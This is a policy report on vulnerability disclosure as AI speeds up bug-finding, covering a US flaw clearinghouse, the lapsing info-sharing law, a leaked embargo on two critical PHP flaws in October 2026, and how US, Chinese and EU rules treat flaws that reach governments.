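The most serious objection is to storing so many unpatched flaws in one place. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand software projects "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The number of flaws a thief could steal depends on how long patches take. If 400 real flaws arrive each month and each waits three months for a patch, the clearinghouse holds about 1,200 at any time, or 600 if patches take half as long.

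Officials said in July that they were designing the distribution system to prevent leaks, but they have not explained how they protect the store of flaws. *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November intruders got into some systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau. The bureau took systems offline and extended filing deadlines. Cybernews lists breaches at the FBI and the CIA in the same few weeks. VINCE is a different system, run by a university institute, and there is no sign that these intruders reached it. Still, the breaches make it harder to take the Treasury's security on trust.

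The danger of theft existed before Gold Eagle, since Anthropic presumably keeps the details of the thousands of unpatched flaws it has reported. The clearinghouse adds another target, with copies of some of the same flaws. It could limit the damage from a theft by deleting each working exploit from its records as soon as the maintainers have it.

Some sceptics saw uses for Gold Eagle. Lorenc thinks telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it is an important job for government. The clearinghouse could also distribute patches that users have written for old software versions the maintainers no longer support. A power company with an outdated software library may benefit more from those patches than from another list of new flaws.

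### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names three other leaders: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and the director of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as a member. He is the force's clearest link to Gold Eagle, because his department manages the clearinghouse.

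Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, published the day after the announcement, that CISA has no place on the task force. The task force is supposed to work with critical infrastructure operators and AI companies, the same groups Gold Eagle needs. No public document appears to specify whether Gold Eagle answers to the task force, or which of the two a power company should call.

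The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters. Counted from the announcement, the deadline would be 1 February 2027. The force will also review how people report breaches and other incidents involving AI. Gold Eagle handles flaws, not incidents, but one event can involve both. If an AI agent breaks into a company through an unknown flaw in its email server, the company has an incident to report and the server's maker has a flaw to patch. A good reporting system would send the flaw to VINCE without making the victim file twice.

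### Why companies share, and the 2015 act

Gold Eagle depends on companies volunteering information, and their lawyers often advise against it. Suppose a bank's AI scan finds a flaw in payment software that several banks use, along with signs that somebody has tried to exploit it. If the bank warns its rivals, someone may accuse the banks of collusion. The log files it shares may contain customers' personal details. A journalist might obtain the bank's report to the government through a public records request.

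The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. (It is often called "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency with the same initials.) Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists its main protections. Companies that share information about cyber threats under the act are exempt from antitrust liability for doing so, and from liability for monitoring their own systems and for disclosing personal information related to a threat. The information they share is exempt from public records laws and keeps its trade secret protection and legal privilege. Federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity.

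None of the listed protections would stop the bank from suing the maker of the payment software over the flaw itself. The act also does little for a lone researcher, who has no rivals to collude with and probably no customers' data. It matters most for the companies that Gold Eagle is meant to bring in, such as banks, utilities and AI developers.

Congress gave the act a ten-year life, which ended on 30 September 2025. Since then it has passed only short extensions.

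| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under the law that reopened the government |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a spending law |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

The February law restored the protections retroactively to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein. A company that shared information during the first lapse was therefore protected in the end, but it couldn't have known it would be when it decided to share.

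At the July launch, a senior official told reporters that without the act Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged". Industry groups made the same point to House leaders that month, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). They probably overstated the risk. The autumn lapse seems to have had little effect on how much companies shared, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*, and researchers could send flaws to CERT/CC long before 2015. But companies may have kept sharing in 2025 because they expected Congress to renew the act within weeks. Repeated extensions are a weaker basis for a new programme, because a company deciding whether to connect its systems to Gold Eagle has to plan years ahead.

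A long renewal has wide support, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the act, won't agree to one unless it includes a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House put a renewal through 2035 into its version of the annual defence bill. On 1 November, 35 business associations urged Congress to keep it in the final text, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. Senate Democrats had voted in July against starting debate on the defence bill, partly over the war with Iran.

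In early December 2026 the act was still in force but due to expire within days. On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a vote on a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. He hoped to release the text that weekend, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026). The act could be extended by a ten-year renewal in the defence bill or another short extension in the funding measure. If Congress passed neither by 11 December, Gold Eagle would have to ask companies to keep sharing without the protections, in the hope that Congress would again restore them retroactively.

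## The PHP flaws of October 2026: a coordinated disclosure that leaked

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, which runs about 70% of websites, fixed two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server. OpenAI had led a private coalition that worked on the flaws in secret for ten weeks, and it later brought in government agencies. The secret leaked two days before the planned release.

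### From an audit finding to a working attack

The first signs of trouble appeared in 2024, during an audit of PHP's source code. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds open-source software, commissioned the audit. OSTIF, the non-profit that later arranged disclosure for DARPA's contest, organised it, and the security firm Quarkslab did the work over two months. The budget was too small to cover everything, so the auditors concentrated on the most critical parts, according to *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) by The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers.

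A developer noticed a problem with how PHP handled running out of memory. PHP's security team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking existing websites, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes on many extensions that outsiders maintain. The team decides by consensus and feared choosing wrongly. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code on a server, and the few people who understood that part of PHP had other work. The fix therefore stalled and restarted for months, according to the Foundation's statement of 21 October, quoted at length in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

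Both flaws are mistakes in how PHP handles memory. In one, PHP runs out of memory partway through a web request and abandons it, and its clean-up code may then treat half-finished data as valid. In the other, a later request may use information left over from an earlier one that refers to memory PHP has since released. PHP rated each flaw 9.2 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, because an attacker needs no password.

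In May 2026, the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a security grant from Alpha-Omega and a new Ecosystem Security Team, which began scanning PHP with AI tools, including Claude Mythos. PHP also joined Patch the Planet, which OpenAI had launched in June. Trail of Bits assigned its whole security research organisation to the first push, and HackerOne and Calif agreed to help sort reports, arrange disclosure and look for more flaws. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, each project starts with a conversation with the maintainers, and engineers review findings before the maintainers see them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's engineers proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects in the first week.

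Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July, at the Foundation's request. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported a working attack with the same root cause as the 2024 problem. OpenAI's researchers independently reported that cause the same day. Wiz, which Google owns, reported further ways to attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026).

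OpenAI presented the discovery as an example of what it calls the Defender's Window, a short period in which defenders can use frontier models to fix software before attackers have equally good ones. But according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first* (Constantin, 2026), Calif said that it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. If Calif is right, the window was already closing, since attackers could have used the same models and studied the same history.

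AI arguably created the danger. According to The Vanguard USA, Wiz's Sagi Tzadik told WIRED that nobody could have exploited the old bug, "at least, not a human one". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) raises the argument that without AI the flaws would have been effectively harmless. They may have been harmless in 2024, but that would have been a poor reason to leave them alone in 2026.

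### Who heard before the public

| Who | How they learned | What they did before the release |
|---|---|---|
| PHP's security team and the Foundation's staff | Their own records from 2024, then Calif's report of 11 August | Wrote and tested fixes for the four supported versions |
| Calif, OpenAI and Wiz | Found the flaws | Looked for related attacks, gave technical help and coordinated the response |
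| Cloudflare | Joined the coordinated work | Wrote filtering rules for its customers |
| Linux distributions and firms that support old PHP versions | Received the patches in advance | Prepared updated packages |
| The Super Intelligence Force, the Office of the National Cyber Director, CISA and foreign agencies | OpenAI and its partners contacted them | No detailed account appears to be public |
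| A few operators of critical infrastructure | Received advice on temporary protection | Could change their settings early |

The government had fairly short notice in at least one case, since the Super Intelligence Force was only 17 days old when the patch came out. When the news broke, the FBI told anyone who couldn't update immediately to take their sites offline, according to TRT Haber's *PHP'deki güvenlik açığı nedeniyle dünya çapında çok sayıda site kapatıldı*. The EU's and Britain's cyber agencies gave similar advice.

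The patch took 71 days from Calif's report, which OpenAI attributed to the major changes that PHP's engine needed. The embargo was shorter than the usual 90 days, but it would have exceeded the 30-day deadline Anthropic plans to apply from January 2027. Counted from 11 August, that deadline would have fallen on 10 September, and its 14-day extension would have ended on 24 September, almost four weeks before the patch was ready. A deadline might have made the maintainers work faster, but it might also have pushed them into the wrong fix, which they had feared since 2024.

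### How the secret got out

News reports disagree about the planned release date. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) gives 21 October. But Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) relays the Foundation's own account, which gives the original date as 22 October, 14:00 UTC. The project moved the release exactly a day earlier when the news leaked, and its public notice gave only the new date, which probably explains the confusion.

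The table combines the Foundation's account with what the internet company Fastly saw on its own network, described in Fastly's *PHP2Shell*. PHP2Shell is the nickname researchers gave the two flaws.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE identifiers spread on forums and social media, with a wrong release time and severity score but no technical details |
| 19:30 | PHP announces the release and moves it to 21 October |
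| About 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake, then deletes it, but copies spread |
| About 23:00 | The advice to infrastructure operators may have leaked |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 05:11 | Fastly sees the first request from the most widespread exploit kit |
| 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
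| 13:34 | The technical advisories appear on GitHub |
| 14:00 | Scheduled release of the patched versions |

One of the first people to post the identifiers was a self-employed consultant with no link to the coalition. He apologised on Hacker News, a technology forum, and said his contact had told him there was no embargo, as her own contact had told her, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. If so, at least two people had passed on the news without the embargo attached. A line in the original message giving the release date and listing who could see the message might have prevented this, and would have taken almost no effort to add.

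Calif's mistake was more damaging because its video gave attackers something to work from. The Foundation believes the video sped up the writing of exploits, although none of those it examined that evening worked. Fastly saw its first PHP2Shell tool eight hours after the video, but won't speculate about what prompted any of the tools it saw.

Chainguard, like other distributors, had received the patch early so that its customers could update at the agreed time. Instead it published finished software images more than six hours ahead of everyone else. The Foundation accused it of letting attackers study the fix while other users waited. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, defended the decision on LinkedIn, saying he had talked to several researchers first, told the group immediately afterwards, and released the fix to the public as well as to Chainguard's customers.

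Lorenc had a point, since scanning was already under way and people who installed his images were safer. But most PHP users get updates from other suppliers, who had kept to the agreement. Tests by Wijayadi and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could probably have identified the flaws from the compiled fix, though it would have had more trouble exploiting them. Six hours also matters when attackers are competing to write the first working exploit.

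The PHP team had reserved the right to release earlier if details became public or attackers began exploiting the flaws, according to Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026). By the morning of 21 October both conditions were arguably met, but the project kept to its 14:00 release because distributors were still preparing their packages. Releasing earlier would have helped people who compile PHP themselves, but everyone who relies on a distributor would have had no package to install while attackers had the full details.

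### Attacks, shutdowns and unpatched servers

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*. Cloudflare saw tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes afterwards, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by late that day.

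These figures don't measure how many people were trying to break in. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws, sent from roughly 3,200 internet addresses by midday on 22 October. About a third of the requests carried a defensive label, such as "authorized exposure check". Attackers can use the same labels, so the share of harmless scanning is unknown. Cloudflare's totals may contain a similar mixture.

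Successful break-ins seem to have been rare at first. WIRED reported that the Foundation had seen none by 24 October. One researcher told TechRadar that most public exploits were unreliable, and that a reliable attack had to get past a protection that randomises where a program keeps its code in memory. According to the Guardian, Amazon's security team described the flaws as "now being broadly exploited in the wild", but it probably meant attempts, since TechRadar reports that Amazon was still checking whether the code it had collected would have worked.

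The headline of Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) describes the exploit as ravaging servers, but the article does not give a number of victims. Nobody appears to have published a count of compromised servers in November either. The lack of a count is weak evidence that few servers were compromised, because quiet data theft may go unnoticed for months.

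Public services were disrupted in several countries. Britain's cybersecurity minister told parliament that 32 government services had gone offline, largely as a precaution. The Netherlands closed DigiD, which citizens use to log in to government services. In Norway, a login system for schools and universities went down. Japan's Finance Ministry and the bank MUFG suspended some online services, and Finland took some government sites offline.

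The leak caused some of these shutdowns. Under the original plan, operators could have installed the fix as soon as they heard the details. Instead, many learned of a serious flaw up to 18 hours before they could get a patch. Others would have shut down anyway while they tested the update. The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) reports that some sites stayed down because different systems needed different patches, and some organisations were still waiting for theirs.

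Estimates of how many servers will stay vulnerable vary widely. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, according to Greig. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, showed a version that the PHP project no longer supports. Cisco's Talos researchers thought that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch, and Tom's Hardware puts the unsupported share at 73%. Many servers hide their version number, which may explain part of the gap. Unsupported versions can still be patched, because some Linux distributions and paid suppliers fix old versions themselves. The PHP team also published minimal fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, according to *News Archive* (2026), PHP's own list of announcements.

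Two days after the release, PHP disclosed a related flaw, CVE-2026-115560, this time without an embargo. The flaw affected fully patched servers and could let an attacker run code, but only with an unusual combination of settings and application code. The project told users to switch off one feature, promised full details with the next regular release, and pointed out that the October advisory had already recommended the same setting. Disclosing the flaw before patching it added little risk because users could protect themselves in a minute or two.

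### Whether the embargo helped

Supporters of coordination can point to Cloudflare, whose rules went live about nine hours before the release, including for customers on its free plan, who did not have to do anything. That matters most to sites on unsupported versions, whose owners might never install a patch. *Cloudflare, PHP açıklarına karşı koruma sağladı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, reports that attackers altered their requests to get round the rules, and that Cloudflare called the rules a temporary measure.

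Cloudflare deployed its rules at about 05:00 UTC, nine hours before the release but roughly nine hours after the video and an hour after the first scanning tool that Fastly saw. They were therefore slightly late for the leak. Cloudflare may have deliberately delayed them, since attackers can test a filter to learn what it blocks.

Somebody outside the coalition may have known earlier. Amazon found an attempt to use the exploit on 17 October against a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract attackers. The request came through a commercial anonymising service, and Amazon doesn't know whether the sender had obtained the coalition's information or found the flaw independently. Even if this was a real attacker, users faced a known danger for four days before the patch, rather than the up to 71 days they would have faced if Calif had published everything on 11 August.

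By the same arithmetic as in the oss-security debate, secrecy was probably the better choice. With a 10% chance that attackers already knew of the flaws in August, working in public would have reduced exposure only if it had produced a fix within about seven days (10% of 71 days). Outside help might well have shortened the work, but not to a week, because every candidate fix risked breaking other people's software. With a 50% chance, the public fix would have had to arrive within 35 days, which is conceivable.

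Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day. Both belonged to a programme that was auditing PHP at the time, so the coincidence is weaker evidence than it seems for the Linux kernel team's experience that several people find AI-discovered flaws at once. Wiz's discovery 13 days later is better evidence, even though Wiz also used GPT-5.6 Sol, along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own.

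The coalition's size probably made the leak more likely. The PHP embargo lasted more than twice as long as the one on curl's serious flaw that autumn, and it involved several companies, government agencies, distributors and infrastructure operators. Both cases fit CERT/CC's warning about large groups and long embargoes, though two cases can't establish a rule. But the PHP team probably couldn't have left anyone out without delaying somebody's update.

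The delay between 2024 and August 2026 is a more serious failure than the leak, and confidentiality may have contributed to it. No outsider knew enough to press for a decision, and no deadline applied, because the team didn't think the problem could be used to take over a server. The team argued over the options for about two years, then produced a fix within ten weeks of seeing a working attack.

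Publishing the unsolved problem in 2024 might have brought in more help, or it might have given somebody with a good model a place to start looking. The Foundation has instead changed its procedures so that its leadership hears much sooner about fixes stuck on hard trade-offs. This should help because the security team operates separately from the Foundation, as *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explained a week before the release. Daubois, a member of the team, described it as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. The Foundation itself has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware.

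### OpenAI's proposal for the next one

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a five-stage procedure for critical flaws that affect many products at once. It says it expects to need one because it has already found several other significant vulnerabilities and expects many more in the coming months. The stages, as Help Net Security describes them, roughly match the PHP response.

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and write a fix. They also point frontier models at the fix to look for ways around it.
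2. Organisations that protect many others get a head start, for example to adapt the fix for an older version or write firewall rules.
3. Responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the plan have settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, responders publish guidance and keep helping people install the patch.

Maintainers would decide who gets early notice, using the criteria OpenAI suggests. Each participant would receive only what it needs, which could range from signs of an intrusion to look for in network logs to a working exploit. The group would reconsider the disclosure date if the flaw leaked, attackers used it, a public code change revealed it, or slow repairs were putting users at greater risk. OpenAI's 2025 policy, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, left the company's timelines open-ended. OpenAI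 has now asked maintainers and others how long an embargo should last.

Limiting what each participant knew would have reduced the damage from Calif's video only if fewer people had had access to the attack. Calif already had it, having discovered it. Limiting information would not have stopped the first leak either. The identifiers contained no technical information, but rumours about them were enough to bring the release forward by a day. OpenAI concedes that even limited details can reveal a vulnerability.

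Reconsidering the date if repairs stall is a good idea and addresses the weakness PHP showed between 2024 and 2026. But the procedure starts when somebody recognises a flaw as critical, which nobody did in 2024. Projects would also have to re-examine bugs they once judged impossible to exploit, and AI has made this review much easier.

The proposal also depends on trust, since nobody can force a participant to keep an embargo. The maintainers' main sanction is to deny an offender early notice next time, which would hurt the offender's customers. Early notice is also worth money to security firms, so OpenAI's promise to apply the same criteria to comparable organisations would be more convincing if somebody published the list of recipients afterwards.

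Published reactions have mostly concerned the PHP response itself. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) called the process in some ways a model for cooperation between researchers and AI companies, but said it broke down "at the moment of truth". The Foundation asked for sustained funding from the companies and governments that depend on PHP, because AI finds flaws faster but doesn't replace experienced engineers. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. The subsidy will help under-resourced organisations find and fix their own problems, but it doesn't pay anyone to settle a dispute about PHP's memory handling.

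OpenAI also asks whether governments or operators should be able to use a vulnerability to patch machines that they own or manage but can no longer log in to. Beyond that, it imagines permanent scanning of the whole internet that either warns a site's owner or installs the patch. Warnings would be fairly uncontroversial and would reach some of the owners of old PHP servers who missed the news in October. But patching a stranger's server without permission could break the site, and in most countries it would probably be a crime without a new law.

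## Laws and policies on flaws that reach the state: the United States, China and the European Union

OpenAI and its partners chose to tell several governments about the PHP flaws before the patch came out. Officials who know of an unpatched flaw can help defenders prepare, but they can also use it to break into computers. American, Chinese and European rules differ on what officials may do with a flaw and on whether a company must report it to them.

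| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Vulnerabilities Equities Process, charter of 2017 | Provisions on security vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021 | Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties since 11 September 2026 |
| Who must report | Federal agencies, to one another | Makers of network products | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU |
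| What triggers a report | An agency learns of a new flaw that is not public | The maker learns of a flaw in its product | The maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product |
| First deadline | None for companies or researchers | Two days | 24 hours |
| Who receives it | A board of ten agencies | The industry ministry, which shares it with the police ministry and the national response team | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |

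### How the American review works

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which US agencies use to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, dates from about 2010. "Equities" are the interests that agencies have at stake. The White House published the charter only in November 2017, in response to demands for openness after the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's tools, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017).

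Ten bodies sit on the review board: the White House budget office, the office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department and has a strong interest in keeping flaws secret, runs the board's secretariat.

Suppose an NSA analyst finds the image-library flaw from the earlier example. The NSA submits it with a recommendation to tell the maintainers or keep it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, and any agency with an interest has five to agree or object. If they disagree, their specialists get seven business days to settle the matter before it goes to the board, which can decide by majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides on disclosure, the NSA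 should tell the maintainers within seven business days where possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The board first considers defence, asking how many people use the library, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It then asks what intelligence or criminal evidence the flaw could yield, and whether agents could get it another way. It also considers how companies and foreign allies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw. The charter does not weight these questions, but the United States Government (2017) commits to disclosing flaws unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using them.

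The exceptions weaken this commitment, because sensitive operations and agreements with foreign or private partners can take a flaw out of the normal process. The details are in a classified annex, and most board members learn only how many flaws each agency has excepted. A contract had a similar effect in 2016, before the charter, when the FBI paid a company to open a dead gunman's iPhone, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

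The public has few figures for judging the result. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, according to the first unclassified count. The board had first considered ten of them in earlier years, so it sometimes reverses its decisions. The government did not say how many flaws it kept secret.

This system does not require outsiders to report anything, and researchers who trust CISA's promise to keep coordinated disclosures out of it have little to lose by reporting flaws to the agency. It is less clear whether the same promise covers reports to Gold Eagle, the voluntary clearinghouse, because no public document appears to apply it to everything Gold Eagle receives. If the government itself finds a flaw using a company's model, the charter should apply, unless the company's agreement falls under the exceptions.

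### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was the NSA's exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. It let an intruder run programs on another machine without a password. In 2017, former officials told *The Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years and gained extraordinary intelligence from it, and that employees had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to hide from Microsoft. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that the exploit had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

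The WannaCry worm began spreading on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It infected more than 200,000 computers and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. NotPetya spread through the same Windows flaw in June and caused damage that the White House later put at $10 billion. The Washington Times (2017) linked the charter's publication that autumn to concern that the government was hoarding exploits and then losing control of them.

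Slow patching explains part of the damage, since most of WannaCry's victims ran Windows 7, which Microsoft had patched in March. But the NSA's years of secrecy made the problem worse. If it had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, owners would have had five years to update instead of two months. Microsoft also still supported Windows XP in 2012. By 2017 it had stopped, and it released an emergency patch for XP only after the worm began spreading.

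A yearly review can also hide how the risk builds up, because a board that considers only the coming year would see a small risk each time. At RAND's median rate of 5.7% a year, a flaw kept for five years has about a 25% chance of becoming public through somebody else's work. At the rate Herr and colleagues found for Chrome, the chance is about 44%. Neither figure includes theft, which is how EternalBlue got out. The government has not said whether EternalBlue ever went through the review.

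### Proposals to change the review in 2026

In June 2026, the intelligence partners known as the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that models capable of serious hacking were months from wide availability, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. The NSA gains less from keeping a flaw secret if others can find it sooner.

The security company Rapid7 has called for an updated process, as Daniel did in *After the Flood*. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) summarises a paper proposing that governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency responders coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally. But no revised charter appears to be public. Executive Order 14409 instead dealt with finding and fixing flaws through the clearinghouse.

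The number of flaws found may force a change anyway. If federal agencies' AI tools found 400 new flaws a month and the agencies disagreed about one in ten, the board would have to settle 40 disputes at each monthly meeting.

AI could also help the board estimate how likely someone else is to find the flaw, which is its hardest question. An agency could run several publicly available models on the same program, without hints, and count how often they found the flaw. If they found it in three runs out of ten, it would be a poor one to keep secret. The test would not account for attackers with better tools, so a failure to find the flaw would be only weak evidence that it is safe to keep secret.

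### China's two-day rule

China's rules cover flaws that nobody has exploited. Three government bodies issued the *Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* in July 2021. The provisions took effect that September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* still listed them as in force in 2026.

Chinese law gives a product's maker two days to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and only encourages other people to report, according to the law firm Han Kun's summary, *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021). English-language accounts often overstate this duty, saying that everyone in China must report every flaw to the government. A maker that refuses to comply after a warning risks a fine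 of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and the manager responsible can also be fined.

Researchers in China may not publish a flaw before the product's maker has dealt with it, unless the maker and the authorities first assess the case for publishing early. They must publish the remedy at the same time as the flaw and may not exaggerate the danger. During major national events, they need the police ministry's approval to publish. They also may not share details of an undisclosed flaw with anyone overseas except the product's maker.

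The overseas restriction fits badly with the cooperative methods in the earlier cases. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in curl may report it to curl's maintainers in Europe. On a plain reading of the rule, she may not send the same report to CERT/CC or join an embargo with foreign security firms. If she tells a Chinese maker, she can expect the ministry to know within two days, so she cannot choose to tell only the maker.

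In November 2021, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud followed the usual international practice and privately reported a severe flaw in the Log4j logging library to its maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation. China's industry ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because it had not told the ministry promptly. In *Dragon Tails*, Scott, Bracket and colleagues (2022) could not establish whether the ministry relied on the new rules or on a contract. Under Han Kun's reading, the two-day duty would not have applied, because Alibaba did not make Log4j. A Chinese company may reasonably conclude that it is safer to report more than the law requires.

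### Whether Chinese reports reach the security services

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission stated in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, exploits flaws submitted to the government. The most detailed evidence is in *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council study that used official documents and membership lists to trace how flaws reach the ministry.

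The industry ministry must share its reports with the police ministry and China's national response team. That team runs its own database and gives data from it to partners, including the Beijing office of a State Security bureau and a military contractor that investigators linked to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

Cary and Del Rosso also found that the response team's database of flaws in industrial control systems listed a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had passed reports to the makers, and the makers had released patches, the flaws should have appeared in the database later. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting flaws in its own products but getting no reports back about flaws that others had found in them.

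The Ministry of State Security also collects flaws outside the 2021 rules, through a separate database whose 151 partner companies must submit flaws to keep their status. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership requirements that these companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found signs that the database delayed publishing serious flaws while hackers used them.

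This evidence shows that the security services can get some of the reports, but no published case traces a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to an attack. Cary and Del Rosso could not access the ministry's platform, which admits only Chinese nationals, and could not tell which users see which reports. They concede that the platform may also strengthen China's defences, because security firms that see the reports could write detection rules before a patch exists.

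The attack figures don't settle the question either. In 2022, Microsoft attributed a rise in Chinese groups' use of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, to the rules. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* then counted a fall from 12 in 2023 to five in 2024. It suggested that China was saving flaws for a crisis, but acknowledged that analysts might be detecting fewer of the attacks. If a rise and a fall both count as signs of the same policy, neither is strong evidence for it. The documents about who has access are stronger evidence.

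The rules also seem to have affected reporting abroad less than critics expected. Scott and colleagues compared public credits for flaws before and after the change and found no large or consistent effect. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the same study found that American trade restrictions on particular Chinese firms clearly reduced those firms' reporting.

Foreign companies have become less willing to share information about flaws with China. In 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to early-warning partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. China's reporting requirement therefore reduces the help its own defenders get.

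### The European Union's 24-hour rule

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for almost any product with software in it, from routers to phone apps. Most of these requirements apply from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on sale.

A maker must report two kinds of event. One is a severe incident that affects the product's security, such as an intruder getting into the system that sends out updates. The other is an "actively exploited" vulnerability, which means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission.

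1. Within 24 hours of learning of the event, the maker sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours of learning of it, the maker describes the product, the general nature of the problem and any steps that users can take.
3. For a vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For an incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour report.

The maker files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the national response team in the country where the maker is based. That team normally passes it to teams in other countries where the product is on sale. The maker also has to tell affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, and organisations that support open-source projects cannot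 be fined at all.

These rules would have allowed the PHP embargo for most of its ten weeks, because the partners had no evidence of attacks. A researcher can report a flaw to a European maker without triggering the reporting deadline, since testing in good faith is not malicious. AI agents make the definition harder to apply. If a company's agent breaks into a stranger's server during a badly configured test, perhaps without anyone intending harm, the maker of the server's software could argue that it has nothing to report.

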